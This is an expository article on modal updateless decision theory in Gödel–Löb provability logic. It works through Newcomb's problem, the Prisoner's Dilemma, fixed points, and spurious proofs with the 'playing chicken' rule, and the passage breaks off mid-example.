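# Modal UDT: updateless decision theory in provability logic

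## Decisions as logical facts and the logic of provability

Modal UDT is a mathematical model of an agent that chooses by searching for proofs. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, this outcome follows", and takes an action that provably leads to the best outcome it can find. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 for agents whose surroundings may contain copies or predictions of them. The model is called "modal" because Vladimir Slepnev wrote it down in 2014 in a modal logic, Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL). Benja Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and others connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) then worked out most of its properties.

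### Newcomb's problem for a program

The standard test case for theories of this kind is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The first always holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, which seems to favour taking both boxes. Yet agents who take only the second box leave with $1,000,000, and agents who take both leave with $1,000.

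In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) wrote Newcomb's problem as a computer program. A program U, the "universe", computes the payoff by calling the agent's program A twice, once to decide whether to fill the big box and once to see which boxes the agent takes. A returns 1 for one box and 2 for both. Because A is deterministic, both calls return the same number, so the payoffs $1,001,000 and $0, which require a mistaken prediction, never occur.

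Suppose that A in fact returns 1, and we want to know what would have happened if it had taken both boxes. "A() = 2" is false in the way that "7 is even" is false, and ordinary logic counts any "if ... then" statement with a false first half as true. So "If A() = 2 then U() = 1,000" is true, but so is the same statement with any other sum in it.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* why the two best-known decision theories also have problems here. Evidential decision theory treats each action as evidence and evaluates it by how good the world is expected to be given that evidence. With an accurate enough description of a deterministic agent, the action it won't take has probability zero, so this expected value is undefined. Causal decision theory varies the action independently of its causes and holds fixed whatever the action doesn't cause. In Newcomb's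 problem, it holds the prediction fixed while the choice varies, so it compares payoffs that no run of the program could produce.

### The idea of updateless decision theory

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, takes the point of view of the algorithm that makes the decision. An algorithm S receives an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Any program that calls S on X, or calls a logically equivalent subroutine on X, will then receive Y. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that contains S, and recommends the output that makes the whole run go best. In Newcomb's problem, S also occurs in the predictor's calculation, so an agent that chooses one box also determines the prediction.

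Dai's first version picked an output for each input separately. A February 2010 revision picks the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, which decision theorists call a policy. McAllister (2011) states the revised rule formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping, finds the best one, and only then looks at the input and returns the output the mapping assigns to it. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent never updates its evaluation on what it observes.

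Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the reason for choosing policies with a blackmail case. A researcher can predict the agent's behavior and has a computer virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, but an agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the virus.

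Modal UDT leaves out observations (an "action" in the model can stand for an entire policy) and concentrates on the other half of Dai's proposal, logical consequences. Dai's 2009 theory left this half open by assuming a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about what would follow from each output. One might try to replace the subroutine with a graph of the world in which every copy of the algorithm depends on a single node, but this requires identifying the copies. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to recognise a copy written in another programming language, or an opponent that matches the agent's choice only 80% of the time.

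### Agents that search for proofs

Proof search gets around the problem of finding copies. Suppose the universe is a program U that contains the agent A in a disguised form. Any proof of what U returns when A returns 1 already accounts for that copy, so the agent only has to search for the proof.

Slepnev's 2011 model does this with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers correctly whether any given program ever stops. With such a device an agent can find out whether a statement has a proof of any length: it asks whether a program that tries all proofs in turn would ever stop. An earlier formalization had capped the length of the proofs, and Slepnev disliked the cap because it was an arbitrary constant which nothing in the universe program determined. The 2011 agent works in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, and goes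 through three steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action, find a payoff that provably follows from it. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

In Newcomb's problem this agent takes one box. The source code of U is enough to prove that one box leads to $1,000,000 and two boxes to $1,000, however A works internally. If the system also proved a different payoff for one box, such as $42, the two results would together prove that the agent does not take one box. By the rule in step 1 the agent would then take one box, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, no such misleading proof exists. Slepnev credits the basic idea jointly to Vladimir Nesov, who had worked out the rule in step 1 earlier that year. The provision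 for giving up is a limitation. Slepnev noted in a reply to readers that actions without a provable payoff are common in games between dissimilar players, and he offered no solution.

The tools for turning such programs into formulas came from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which studied programs that play a single round of the game after reading each other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The paper described "modal agents", which decide by checking what PA can prove about the opponent, and expressed them as formulas of GL. Fallenstein and LaVictoire were among its six authors.

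In November 2014 Slepnev brought the two lines of work together. The smallest agent in Slepnev (2014), *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, has one action a, which it can take or not take, and one desired outcome o. It takes the action exactly when PA proves that a implies o. In symbols,

a ↔ □(a → o),

where □ means "PA proves that". The same post extends the definition to any finite number of actions and outcomes. The AI Alignment Forum's copy bears the date 24 August 2017, apparently because someone re-imported it, but readers were already replying to the post on 5 November 2014.

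Slepnev claimed credit only for the mathematical model, not for the ideas, which the post also attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Dai and Nesov. LaVictoire, surveying the work in March 2015, believed this was the first time anyone had constructed a UDT algorithm in provability logic. Fallenstein and LaVictoire developed most of the later theory. Fallenstein answered the post with general definitions of a decision theory and a decision problem, wrote a tutorial on translating programs into formulas, and later proved the main optimality results. LaVictoire found one of the obstacles to extending those results and wrote an introduction to the subject, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015).

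### The logic GL and Löb's theorem

GL adds one symbol, the box □, to the variables (p, q, ...), constants (⊤ for true and ⊥ for false) and connectives of ordinary propositional logic. We read □φ as "PA proves φ". Since formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers, this is itself a statement about numbers, and every formula without variables translates into a definite sentence of arithmetic. For instance, ¬□⊥ becomes the sentence that PA does not prove a contradiction, which means that PA is consistent.

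The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the axioms. Every propositional tautology is one, and so is every formula of these two forms:

- □(p → q) → (□p → □q)
- □(□p → p) → □p

GL has two inference rules: q follows from p and p → q, and if φ is a theorem, so is □φ. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with arithmetical sentences.

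The axioms don't include □p → p because PA cannot prove it in general, even though what PA proves is true. The axiom □(□p → p) → □p shows how severe this restriction is. It expresses Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955: PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only if PA already proves φ.

Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. By a standard construction of Gödel's, there is a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to □B → φ. The following argument can be carried out within PA. If B is provable, then so is □B → φ, and therefore □□B implies □φ. But if B is provable, then □□B also holds. So □B implies □φ, which implies φ by assumption. PA therefore proves □B → φ, which is equivalent to B, so it proves B. It follows that PA proves □B, and from □B and □B → φ it proves φ.

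Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. In that case □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. If PA proved this, by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

In the report that MIRI announced, LaVictoire says that Löb's theorem matters for decisions because it captures the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. For example, in their work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Barasz and colleagues call an agent FairBot if it cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look self-consistent. Let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The definition makes □A → A provable, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A,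 and the two copies cooperate. Slepnev had found this result earlier, in an unpublished draft.

### Fixed points

The definitions of Slepnev's agent and FairBot both mention the agent's own action. Such a definition could be empty, like A ↔ A, which holds whatever A is, or contradictory, like A ↔ ¬A, which has no solution. These agents avoid both problems because their own action occurs in the definition only inside a box. A variable that occurs in a formula only inside boxes is called modalized in that formula, and a formula is fully modalized if all its variables are.

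The fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, covers this situation. If p is modalized in F(p), an algorithm can find a formula A, not containing p, for which GL proves A ↔ F(A). The solution is unique up to provable equivalence, so if B is another solution, GL proves A ↔ B. The theorem also holds for several formulas with several unknowns, which is needed for a model with many actions. Barasz and colleagues also prove uniqueness for sentences of arithmetic in general. Any program whose output provably satisfies the equation therefore behaves as the fixed point does, regardless of its code.

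In *From halting oracles to modal logic*, Fallenstein (2014) uses this to translate programs into modal formulas. For example, suppose a universe returns 10 if the agent takes action a₁ and 5 otherwise, and the agent takes a₁ if it finds a proof that doing so yields 10. If a stands for "the agent takes a₁" and o for "the universe returns 10", then the universe's code gives o ↔ a and the agent's code gives a ↔ □(a → o). Substituting a for o gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since a → a is a tautology, the fixed point is ⊤, and the agent takes a₁.

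In this example, a appears outside any box in the universe's formula, while everything in the agent's formula is inside a box. Fallenstein connects this difference to what the two programs can do. The universe can run the agent and use the result, but an agent can't run a universe that contains it, even with the source code, so it has to use abstract reasoning such as proofs.

### Evaluating formulas by levels

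We can find these fixed points without any proofs. Like other modal logics, GL has a possible-worlds semantics, in which □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it. For formulas without variables, one chain of worlds is enough, which we can number as levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. The connectives work as usual within each level, and □φ is true at level n if φ is true at every level below n.

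No levels lie below level 0, so every boxed formula, including □⊥, is true there. One can think of level 0 as a world where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. Because ⊥ is false at level 0, □⊥ is false at level 1 and every higher level. A formula without variables is true of the actual natural numbers if it is true at all sufficiently high levels, and PA proves it if it is true at every level.

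In the equation A ↔ □¬A, the right-hand side is a boxed formula, so A is true at level 0. At any later level, A is true only if ¬A holds at every lower level. Level 0 is always among these, and ¬A fails there, so A is false at every later level. The formula □⊥ has the same truth values, so by uniqueness A is equivalent to □⊥.

The calculation also shows why fixed points exist and are unique. When A occurs only inside boxes, its value at each level depends only on its values at lower levels, so working from the bottom up determines every value uniquely. Once a boxed formula becomes false, it stays false, because the level where the formula inside the box is false lies below every later level. Each box therefore changes its value at most once, and all the values soon settle.

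| Equation | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up | Fixed point | True of the natural numbers? | Provable in PA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ↔ □A | true | true | true | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| A ↔ □¬A | true | false | false | □⊥ | no | no |
| A ↔ ¬□A | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ | yes | no |

The formula A ↔ □A describes FairBot playing against its copy. A ↔ ¬□A defines Gödel's sentence, which is true if and only if PA does not prove it and is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

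The equation A ↔ □¬A describes Slepnev's small agent in two different worlds. In the first, the desired outcome is impossible (o is ⊥). In the second, it comes about exactly when the agent does not act (o is ¬a). In both, a → o amounts to ¬a, and the agent's action is equivalent to □⊥, which is false of the natural numbers, so the agent does not act. Its inaction changes nothing in the first world and secures the outcome in the second. The agent is deterministic and its inaction is a fact of arithmetic, but PA, the theory in which it searches for proofs, cannot prove that fact, because the sentence "the agent does not act" is ¬□⊥, which fails at level 0.

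A stronger theory does reach it. PA+n is PA with the extra axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row, so PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent and PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is. On the chain, □ⁿ⊥ is true at levels 0 to n − 1 and false from level n upwards. PA+n proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ, and this formula is true at every level below n because ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false there. So PA+n proves φ if φ is true at level n and every level above it.

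Barasz and colleagues needed this for PrudentBot, an agent meant to cooperate with FairBot but exploit opponents that cooperate unconditionally. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which is equivalent to □⊥. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is false at level 0 and true from level 1 on. If PrudentBot ran both checks in PA, it could not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against FairBot. With the second check in PA+1, the two cooperate.

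## How modal UDT chooses, worked on Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's simplest agent decides whether to take a single action and has a single desired outcome. Newcomb's problem has four conceivable payoffs, so the general model replaces each single formula with a list of formulas.

### Universes, agents and the boxes between them

A universe with n outcomes is a list of formulas without variables, U₁, ..., Uₙ, such that GL proves that exactly one is true. Uⱼ means that the j-th best outcome occurs, and outcomes the agent likes equally share a formula. An agent with m actions is a list of the same kind, A₁, ..., Aₘ, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i.

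A decision problem describes a universe with the agent left unspecified, so its formulas P₁, ..., Pₙ contain variables a₁, ..., aₘ for the possible actions. A modal decision theory describes an agent with the universe left unspecified, so its formulas T₁, ..., Tₘ contain variables u₁, ..., uₙ for the possible outcomes. GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true. Fallenstein's definitions also require the decision theory to be fully modalized, which means that its variables can appear only inside boxes, because the agent can only reason about the universe. A decision problem can use its variables anywhere, because a universe can run the agent it contains.

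Without the condition, some pairings of a decision theory and a problem would have no result. For example, the theory might choose action 1 exactly when the best outcome does not occur, while in the problem the best outcome occurs exactly when the agent takes action 1. Together they require A₁ ↔ ¬A₁, which is a contradiction.

Under this condition, every theory has exactly one result on every problem. We substitute the problem's formulas for the variables u₁, ..., uₙ in the theory. Each of those variables is inside a box, so every action variable the substitution introduces is inside a box too. The fixed point theorem then gives formulas A₁, ..., Aₘ for the agent's actions, and substituting these into the decision problem gives the outcome. Any other solution is provably equivalent to this one and leads to the same outcome, because GL lets us swap provably equivalent formulas even inside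 boxes, as *A primer on provability logic* explains. Barasz and colleagues had proved a similar result for two modal agents playing each other, whose actions depend only on their formulas, not on other details of their source code.

### The search and its formula

Modal UDT is one particular modal decision theory. It works as follows:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome j, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, take action i and stop.
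3. If the search ends without finding any such proof, take a default action chosen in advance.

As a formula, the condition for taking an action i other than the default is

Aᵢ ↔ ⋁ⱼ [ □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) ∧ ⋀ ¬□(Aₖ → Uₗ) ].

The large ⋁ means "for at least one outcome j". The first box means that PA proves that action i leads to outcome j. The large ⋀ part means that, for every pair of an action k and an outcome l that comes earlier in the search, PA does not prove that k leads to l. So the agent takes action i if and only if the first successful pair in the search contains i. The formula for the default action is the same, except that it is also true if PA proves no implication for any pair. Since there is either a first successful pair or none, exactly one action formula is true.

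The formula for Aᵢ contains variables for the agent's own actions as well as for the outcomes, but a decision theory should contain only outcome variables. The fixed point theorem removes the action variables by replacing the equations with equivalent formulas in u₁, ..., uₙ alone. Barasz and colleagues note that these formulas stay modalized.

Slepnev's original post worked out the smallest case, in which the agent either acts (a) or doesn't, and the desired outcome either occurs (o) or doesn't. If the search checks acting first and the default is not to act, the agent acts exactly when

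□(a → o) ∨ (□(a → ¬o) ∧ ¬□(¬a → o)).

The second half may look odd, because it makes the agent act when PA proves that acting leads to the bad outcome, provided that PA doesn't prove that refraining leads to the good one. Modal UDT prefers a provable bad outcome to one it can prove nothing about, which matters in the second version of Newcomb's problem below.

The halting-oracle agent of 2011 first checked whether there was a proof that it would not take some action, and if there was, it took that action. Modal UDT needs no separate step for this, because a proof of ¬Aᵢ yields a proof of Aᵢ → U₁, and the search starts with U₁.

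### A predictor that runs the agent

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem the predictor simulates the agent. Let action 1 be taking one box and action 2 taking both. From best to worst, the outcomes are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. A correct simulation rules out the first and the last, so the decision problem is the list

(⊥, a₁, a₂, ⊥).

We can compute the agent's action from the definition by evaluating the formulas level by level. For each level, the second column of these tables gives the first implication in the search whose box is true there.

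| Level | First implication found | Action | Payoff at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box → $1,001,000 | one box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two boxes → $1,001,000 | two boxes | $1,000 |
| 2 and up | one box → $1,000,000 | one box | $1,000,000 |

At level 0 every boxed formula is true, so the agent takes the first action on its list, which is one box. At level 1 a boxed formula is true if the formula inside it holds at level 0. "One box → $1,001,000" fails at level 0 because the agent takes one box and doesn't get $1,001,000. "Two boxes → $1,001,000" holds there only because the agent doesn't take two boxes, so the agent takes two boxes at level 1. This makes the second implication false at level 1 and its boxed form false from level 2 on. The search then reaches "one box → $1,000,000". In this problem that implication is a₁ → a₁, which is true at every level, so the agent takes one box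 from level 2 on.

A statement that holds at all sufficiently high levels is true of the natural numbers, so the agent does take one box and gets $1,000,000. PA cannot prove that the agent takes one box, because that statement fails at level 1, but PA+2 can. PA does prove that if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000, and this proof is enough for the agent to choose one box.

The same calculation covers a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* uses payoffs of 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The copy always makes the same move, so the first and last outcomes are impossible. With cooperation as action 1, the formulas are again (⊥, a₁, a₂, ⊥), and the agent cooperates. A causal decision theorist who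 gives the copy a fixed probability p of cooperating would expect 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, and so would defect.

The agent does not need to be told that its opponent is a copy. If A and B are the two players' actions, swapping A and B turns each player's equation into the other's, so swapping them in a solution also gives a solution. Since the solution is unique, GL proves that A and B are equivalent.

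### A predictor that searches for proofs

Now suppose that the predictor doesn't run the agent. It fills the big box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take one box, that is, if □a₁ is true. All four payoffs are now conceivable, and the decision problem becomes

(a₂ ∧ □a₁, a₁ ∧ □a₁, a₂ ∧ ¬□a₁, a₁ ∧ ¬□a₁).

For example, the agent gets $1,001,000 if it takes both boxes although PA proves that it takes one.

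In February 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares tested this case on a computer. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the Prisoner's Dilemma paper, had already written a program to work out what modal agents do against each other. The *Primer* had left open whether its methods would also work for UDT. Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But formulas without variables are much easier to decide. Because each box changes its value at most once, the number of levels to check is at most one more than the number of boxes.

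Fallenstein and Soares added modal UDT to the program in a few lines of Haskell. The new function takes the decision problem, the default action and a number ℓ, and searches for proofs in PA+ℓ. According to its output, modal UDT takes its default action against the proof-searching predictor, whatever that default is. This contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard. They rechecked the proof, found a mistake, and then proved by hand that the program was right. The second proof was useful because Fallenstein had warned that they wrote the code quickly and could not guarantee it.

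The levels show how this happens. If the search checks one-boxing first, the definition gives this table:

| Level | First implication found | Action | Big box | Payoff at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box → $1,001,000 | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two boxes → $1,001,000 | two boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | two boxes → $1,001,000 | two boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one box → $1,000,000 | one box | empty | $0 |
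| 4 and up | none | default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |

Things go wrong at level 1, where the agent takes two boxes. Whether □a₁ holds there depends only on level 0, where the agent takes one box, so the big box is full and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. "Two boxes → $1,001,000" is therefore still true at level 1, while "two boxes → $1,000" is false there, so PA can't prove it. The big box is empty from level 2 on. By level 4 each of the eight implications has failed at some level, so the agent takes its default action. It gets $1,000 if the default is to take both boxes and $0 if the default is to take one. A program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, because PA can easily prove what it does.

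Löb's theorem explains why the proof is missing. "If the agent takes two boxes, it gets $1,000" is equivalent to "if the agent takes two boxes, PA does not prove that it takes one", whose contrapositive is □A₁ → A₁. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves A₁. So the agent could learn what two-boxing pays only if PA proved that the agent takes one box.

The result depends on the order of the search. With two-boxing checked first, the calculation comes out differently:

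| Level | First implication found | Action | Big box | Payoff at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | two boxes → $1,001,000 | two boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | two boxes → $1,001,000 | two boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 2 | one box → $1,001,000 | one box | empty | $0 |
| 3 and up | one box → $0 | one box | empty | $0 |

The agent never uses its default here. PA proves that one-boxing leads to $0 and proves nothing about two-boxing, which pays $1,001,000 at level 0 and $1,000 at level 1. The agent therefore one-boxes and settles for $0, the worst outcome on the list, because it can't prove that either action leads to any other outcome.

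The box is empty in both orders because PA does not prove that the agent takes one box. Suppose PA did prove this. It would then also prove "two boxes → $1,001,000", since the first half of that implication would be provably false. The agent would therefore find a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, and take that action. If the action were two-boxing, PA would have proved something false, namely that the agent takes one box. If it were one-boxing, PA would have proved that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, which is also false. Both cases are impossible because PA proves only truths.

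Letting the agent search for proofs in PA+ℓ doesn't help if the predictor still uses PA. If the agent checks one-boxing first, it takes one box at levels 0 to ℓ and then follows the same sequence as before: two boxes, two boxes, one box, default. Fallenstein later proved a more general theorem about predictors that use proofs.

### What the model leaves out

Unlike modal UDT, full UDT covers agents that make observations. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write both of Dai's versions as formulas. UDT 1.0 is the first version, which treats each observation separately:

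π\*(o) = argmax over actions a of E(u | π\*(o) = a).

Here π\* is the agent's policy, o is an observation, u is utility and E is the expected value according to the agent's prior beliefs. UDT 1.1 is the 2010 revision:

π\* = argmax over policies π of E(u | π\* = π).

Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that must press a red or a green button in each of two rounds. It forgets its first choice before the second round, though it knows which round it is in. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. An agent using UDT 1.0 may press red if it expects to press red in the other round. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and presses green.

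If the actions in modal UDT stand for policies, the button case has four actions, and PA trivially proves that "green both times" leads to $10. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. An agent with two possible responses to each of 64 observations has 2⁶⁴ policies.

Probabilities are a more serious gap, though known chances cause little trouble. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $45 on average and refusing is worth nothing, so we can rank these averages as outcomes 1 and 2. It is harder to say what the agent should do when it is unsure what follows from its action and has no proof either way. Soares and Fallenstein consider replacing proofs with expected utility conditional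 on the statement that the agent takes action a. Like evidential decision theory, this has trouble with zero-probability actions, and they offer no solution.

The model also ignores limits on computation, since no actual program can check every possible proof. Soares and Fallenstein accept this in a definition of the best choice that nobody means to run. But the missing limit changes the answer when the predictor searches for proofs. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (LaVictoire, 2015) gives two examples. In the first, the predictor searches all proofs in PA. The agent searches only proofs up to length N, but it searches in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Its search is finite, so PA can prove what it does by following the computation to its end. This also yields a ZFC proof of "two boxes → $1,001,000",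 which caused the problem above, but that proof is longer than N, so the agent never finds it.

LaVictoire's second example swaps the theories and limits, so the predictor searches ZFC for proofs up to length N and the agent searches PA for proofs of any length. PA can verify the predictor's computation, so it proves what is in the box. Whatever that is, taking both boxes provably pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can prove in advance that the agent will do this, so it leaves the box empty.

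Later work on UDT has mostly moved from proofs to expected utilities. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would have no reason to modify itself. They show that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification if a policy's expected utility depends only on the behavior it produces. For UDT 1.0 they need further assumptions, including that the agent is certain it follows the UDT 1.0 rule. They call their results sketches, and their formulas assume a probability distribution that already covers the agent's own choices.

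An agent with limited computing time can't easily obtain such a distribution. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a method developed at MIRI that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a problem for UDT because UDT is supposed to act as it would have wanted to commit itself at the outset. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra consistency conditions on the probabilities would make UDT 1.0 workable in this setting, but have not yet proved it.

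## Spurious proofs and the counterfactuals they distort

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and keeps whatever it takes. It has its own source code and that of the universe, and it searches for proofs in PA of statements of the form "if the agent takes this action, it gets this much". For each action it stores the first payoff it can prove, and then it takes the action with the highest stored payoff. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how this agent can end up with the $5, even though one would expect it to take the $10.

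If PA proves that the agent doesn't take $10, it also proves "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0", because an implication with a false antecedent is true. This proof is spurious because it has nothing to do with what the $10 is worth, but the search treats it like any other proof.

### How the agent ends up with $5

Let A₅ and A₁₀ mean that the agent takes $5 or $10. The agent tries the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order, starting with $5 for the first action and $0 for the second. The order is part of the source code, so PA can reason about it:

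1. PA proves that taking $5 pays $5. This is the first payoff on the list for that action, so the agent stores $5, and PA can prove that it does.
2. Now assume □A₅, that is, PA proves that the agent takes $5. Then PA also proves ¬A₁₀.
3. It follows that PA proves "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0". This is the first payoff on the other list, so the agent stores $0.
4. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes $5. The assumption □A₅ has led to A₅.
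5. PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves □A₅ → A₅. By Löb's theorem, it proves A₅.

PA proves only truths, so the agent does take $5. The argument contains no false statements. "If the agent takes $10, it gets $0" is true, but only because the agent acts on it and doesn't take the $10.

Steps 1 and 3 depend on the agent knowing its search order. Without that knowledge, PA could not derive "the agent finds this proof before any other" from "a proof exists".

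Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, and gives a version in which another program supplies the proof. The agent checks the proof and acts on it if it is valid. The other program looks for a proof that $5 is the best available payoff. If it finds one, the agent takes $5, which makes the conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Checking that every proof is valid therefore doesn't protect the agent.

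Slepnev also describes how this could happen by accident. If the universe runs a long computation before it pays out the $10, the genuine proof about the $10 has to follow that computation, while the spurious one can skip it. A search that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious proof first.

### Playing chicken

Nesov's remedy was the rule in Slepnev's halting-oracle agent that if PA proves the agent doesn't take some action, the agent takes it at once. This became known as "playing chicken with the universe". The rule blocks the argument above at step 4. If PA proved A₅, it would prove ¬A₁₀, and the rule would make the agent take the $10. PA can then no longer prove that □A₅ implies A₅, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

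Benson-Tilsen studies whether a better search order could replace such an odd rule, for agents with finitely many actions in a universe where the payoff depends only on the action. Let uᵢ be the true payoff of action i and fᵢ the first payoff on its list. The agent always stores one of these two. PA proves the true payoff, so the agent stores uᵢ unless PA also proves a different one. In that case, the two together prove that the agent doesn't take action i, which makes every payoff provable for action i, so the agent stores fᵢ.

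The agent's choice therefore depends only on the numbers uᵢ and fᵢ. Benson-Tilsen defines action k as dominating action i if uₖ and fₖ are both greater than fᵢ, and adds a rule for ties. The agent takes the one action that dominates every action with a higher true payoff and is not dominated by any action with a lower true payoff. In the example, the $5 action's true payoff and first payoff are both $5, and the list for the $10 action starts with $0. So the $5 action dominates the $10 action, and the agent takes the $5. If the list for the $10 action started with $10, the agent would take the $10.

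But whoever sets the order may not know the payoffs in advance. Suppose action A's list starts with the lowest number. If action B's actual payoff is higher than that number, B dominates A, and the agent will never take A, however high A's payoff is. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the only orders that guarantee the best payoff in every such universe are those in which each list starts with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol for infinity if there is no highest. This amounts to playing chicken, because any action that the agent provably doesn't take then gets the highest score.

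Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities, either. The natural equivalent is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for probabilities over logical theories, this might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

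### Why modal UDT needs no separate rule

Modal UDT already searches in the right order, because it tries the best outcome first for every action. So if PA proves ¬Aᵢ for some action i, the search stops at an action that provably leads to the best outcome, and the agent really does get that outcome. (The action it takes can't be i itself, or PA would have proved something false.)

So either PA doesn't prove of any action that the agent won't take it, or the agent gets the best outcome anyway. Both cases occur in the choice between $5 and $10. If the search checks the $5 action first, the agent takes $5 at level 0 and $10 at every later level, so PA can't rule out either action. If it checks the $10 action first, the agent takes $10 at every level. PA then proves both that the agent doesn't take $5 and that if it takes $5, it gets $10. The second proof is spurious but harmless, because the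 agent has already found that taking $10 pays $10.

### Judging another program's choice

The argument relies on the agent acting on what it finds. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that one could also use the same search to judge which action some other program should have taken. They consider a program that always picks Low, in an environment where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA proves that the program doesn't pick Med, so PA also proves "if the program picks Med, it gets 3". If the search checks Med before High, it recommends Med. No contradiction follows, because the program picks Low whatever the search recommends.

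Fallenstein proposed a repaired definition in *Third-person counterfactuals*. Under this definition, action i leads to outcome j if PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ and does not prove ¬Aᵢ. In terms of levels, the agent must take action i on at least one level, and outcome j must occur on every level where the agent takes action i.

The definition can fail to give an answer in two ways. If PA proves ¬Aᵢ, no level is available for judging action i. If the agent takes action i at several levels with different outcomes, the result is ambiguous. For the program that always picks Low, the definition gives no answer about Med or High, which Fallenstein thinks is reasonable. The formula for "the program picks Low" is ⊤. Once we substitute it into the formulas for the universe, we can't distinguish it from any other ⊤ there, so we can't tell which parts of the universe depend on the program.

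Fallenstein calls an agent and its universe "fully informative" if every action leads to some outcome in this sense. In these cases, modal UDT always takes an action that leads to the best available outcome. The proof is short, since the search can't find an outcome better than the definition allows and must stop when it reaches the best one. Fallenstein calls the result rather trivial, but it lets us ask whether an agent could have done better by acting differently, rather than whether a different agent would have done better.

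The definition is also useful for spotting modal UDT's failure against the proof-searching predictor in Newcomb's problem. If the search checks one-boxing first, each action's payoff varies from level to level, so both actions are ambiguous.

### A confident wrong answer

Fallenstein also found a problem in which the repaired definition gives a clear answer that seems wrong. There are two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst:

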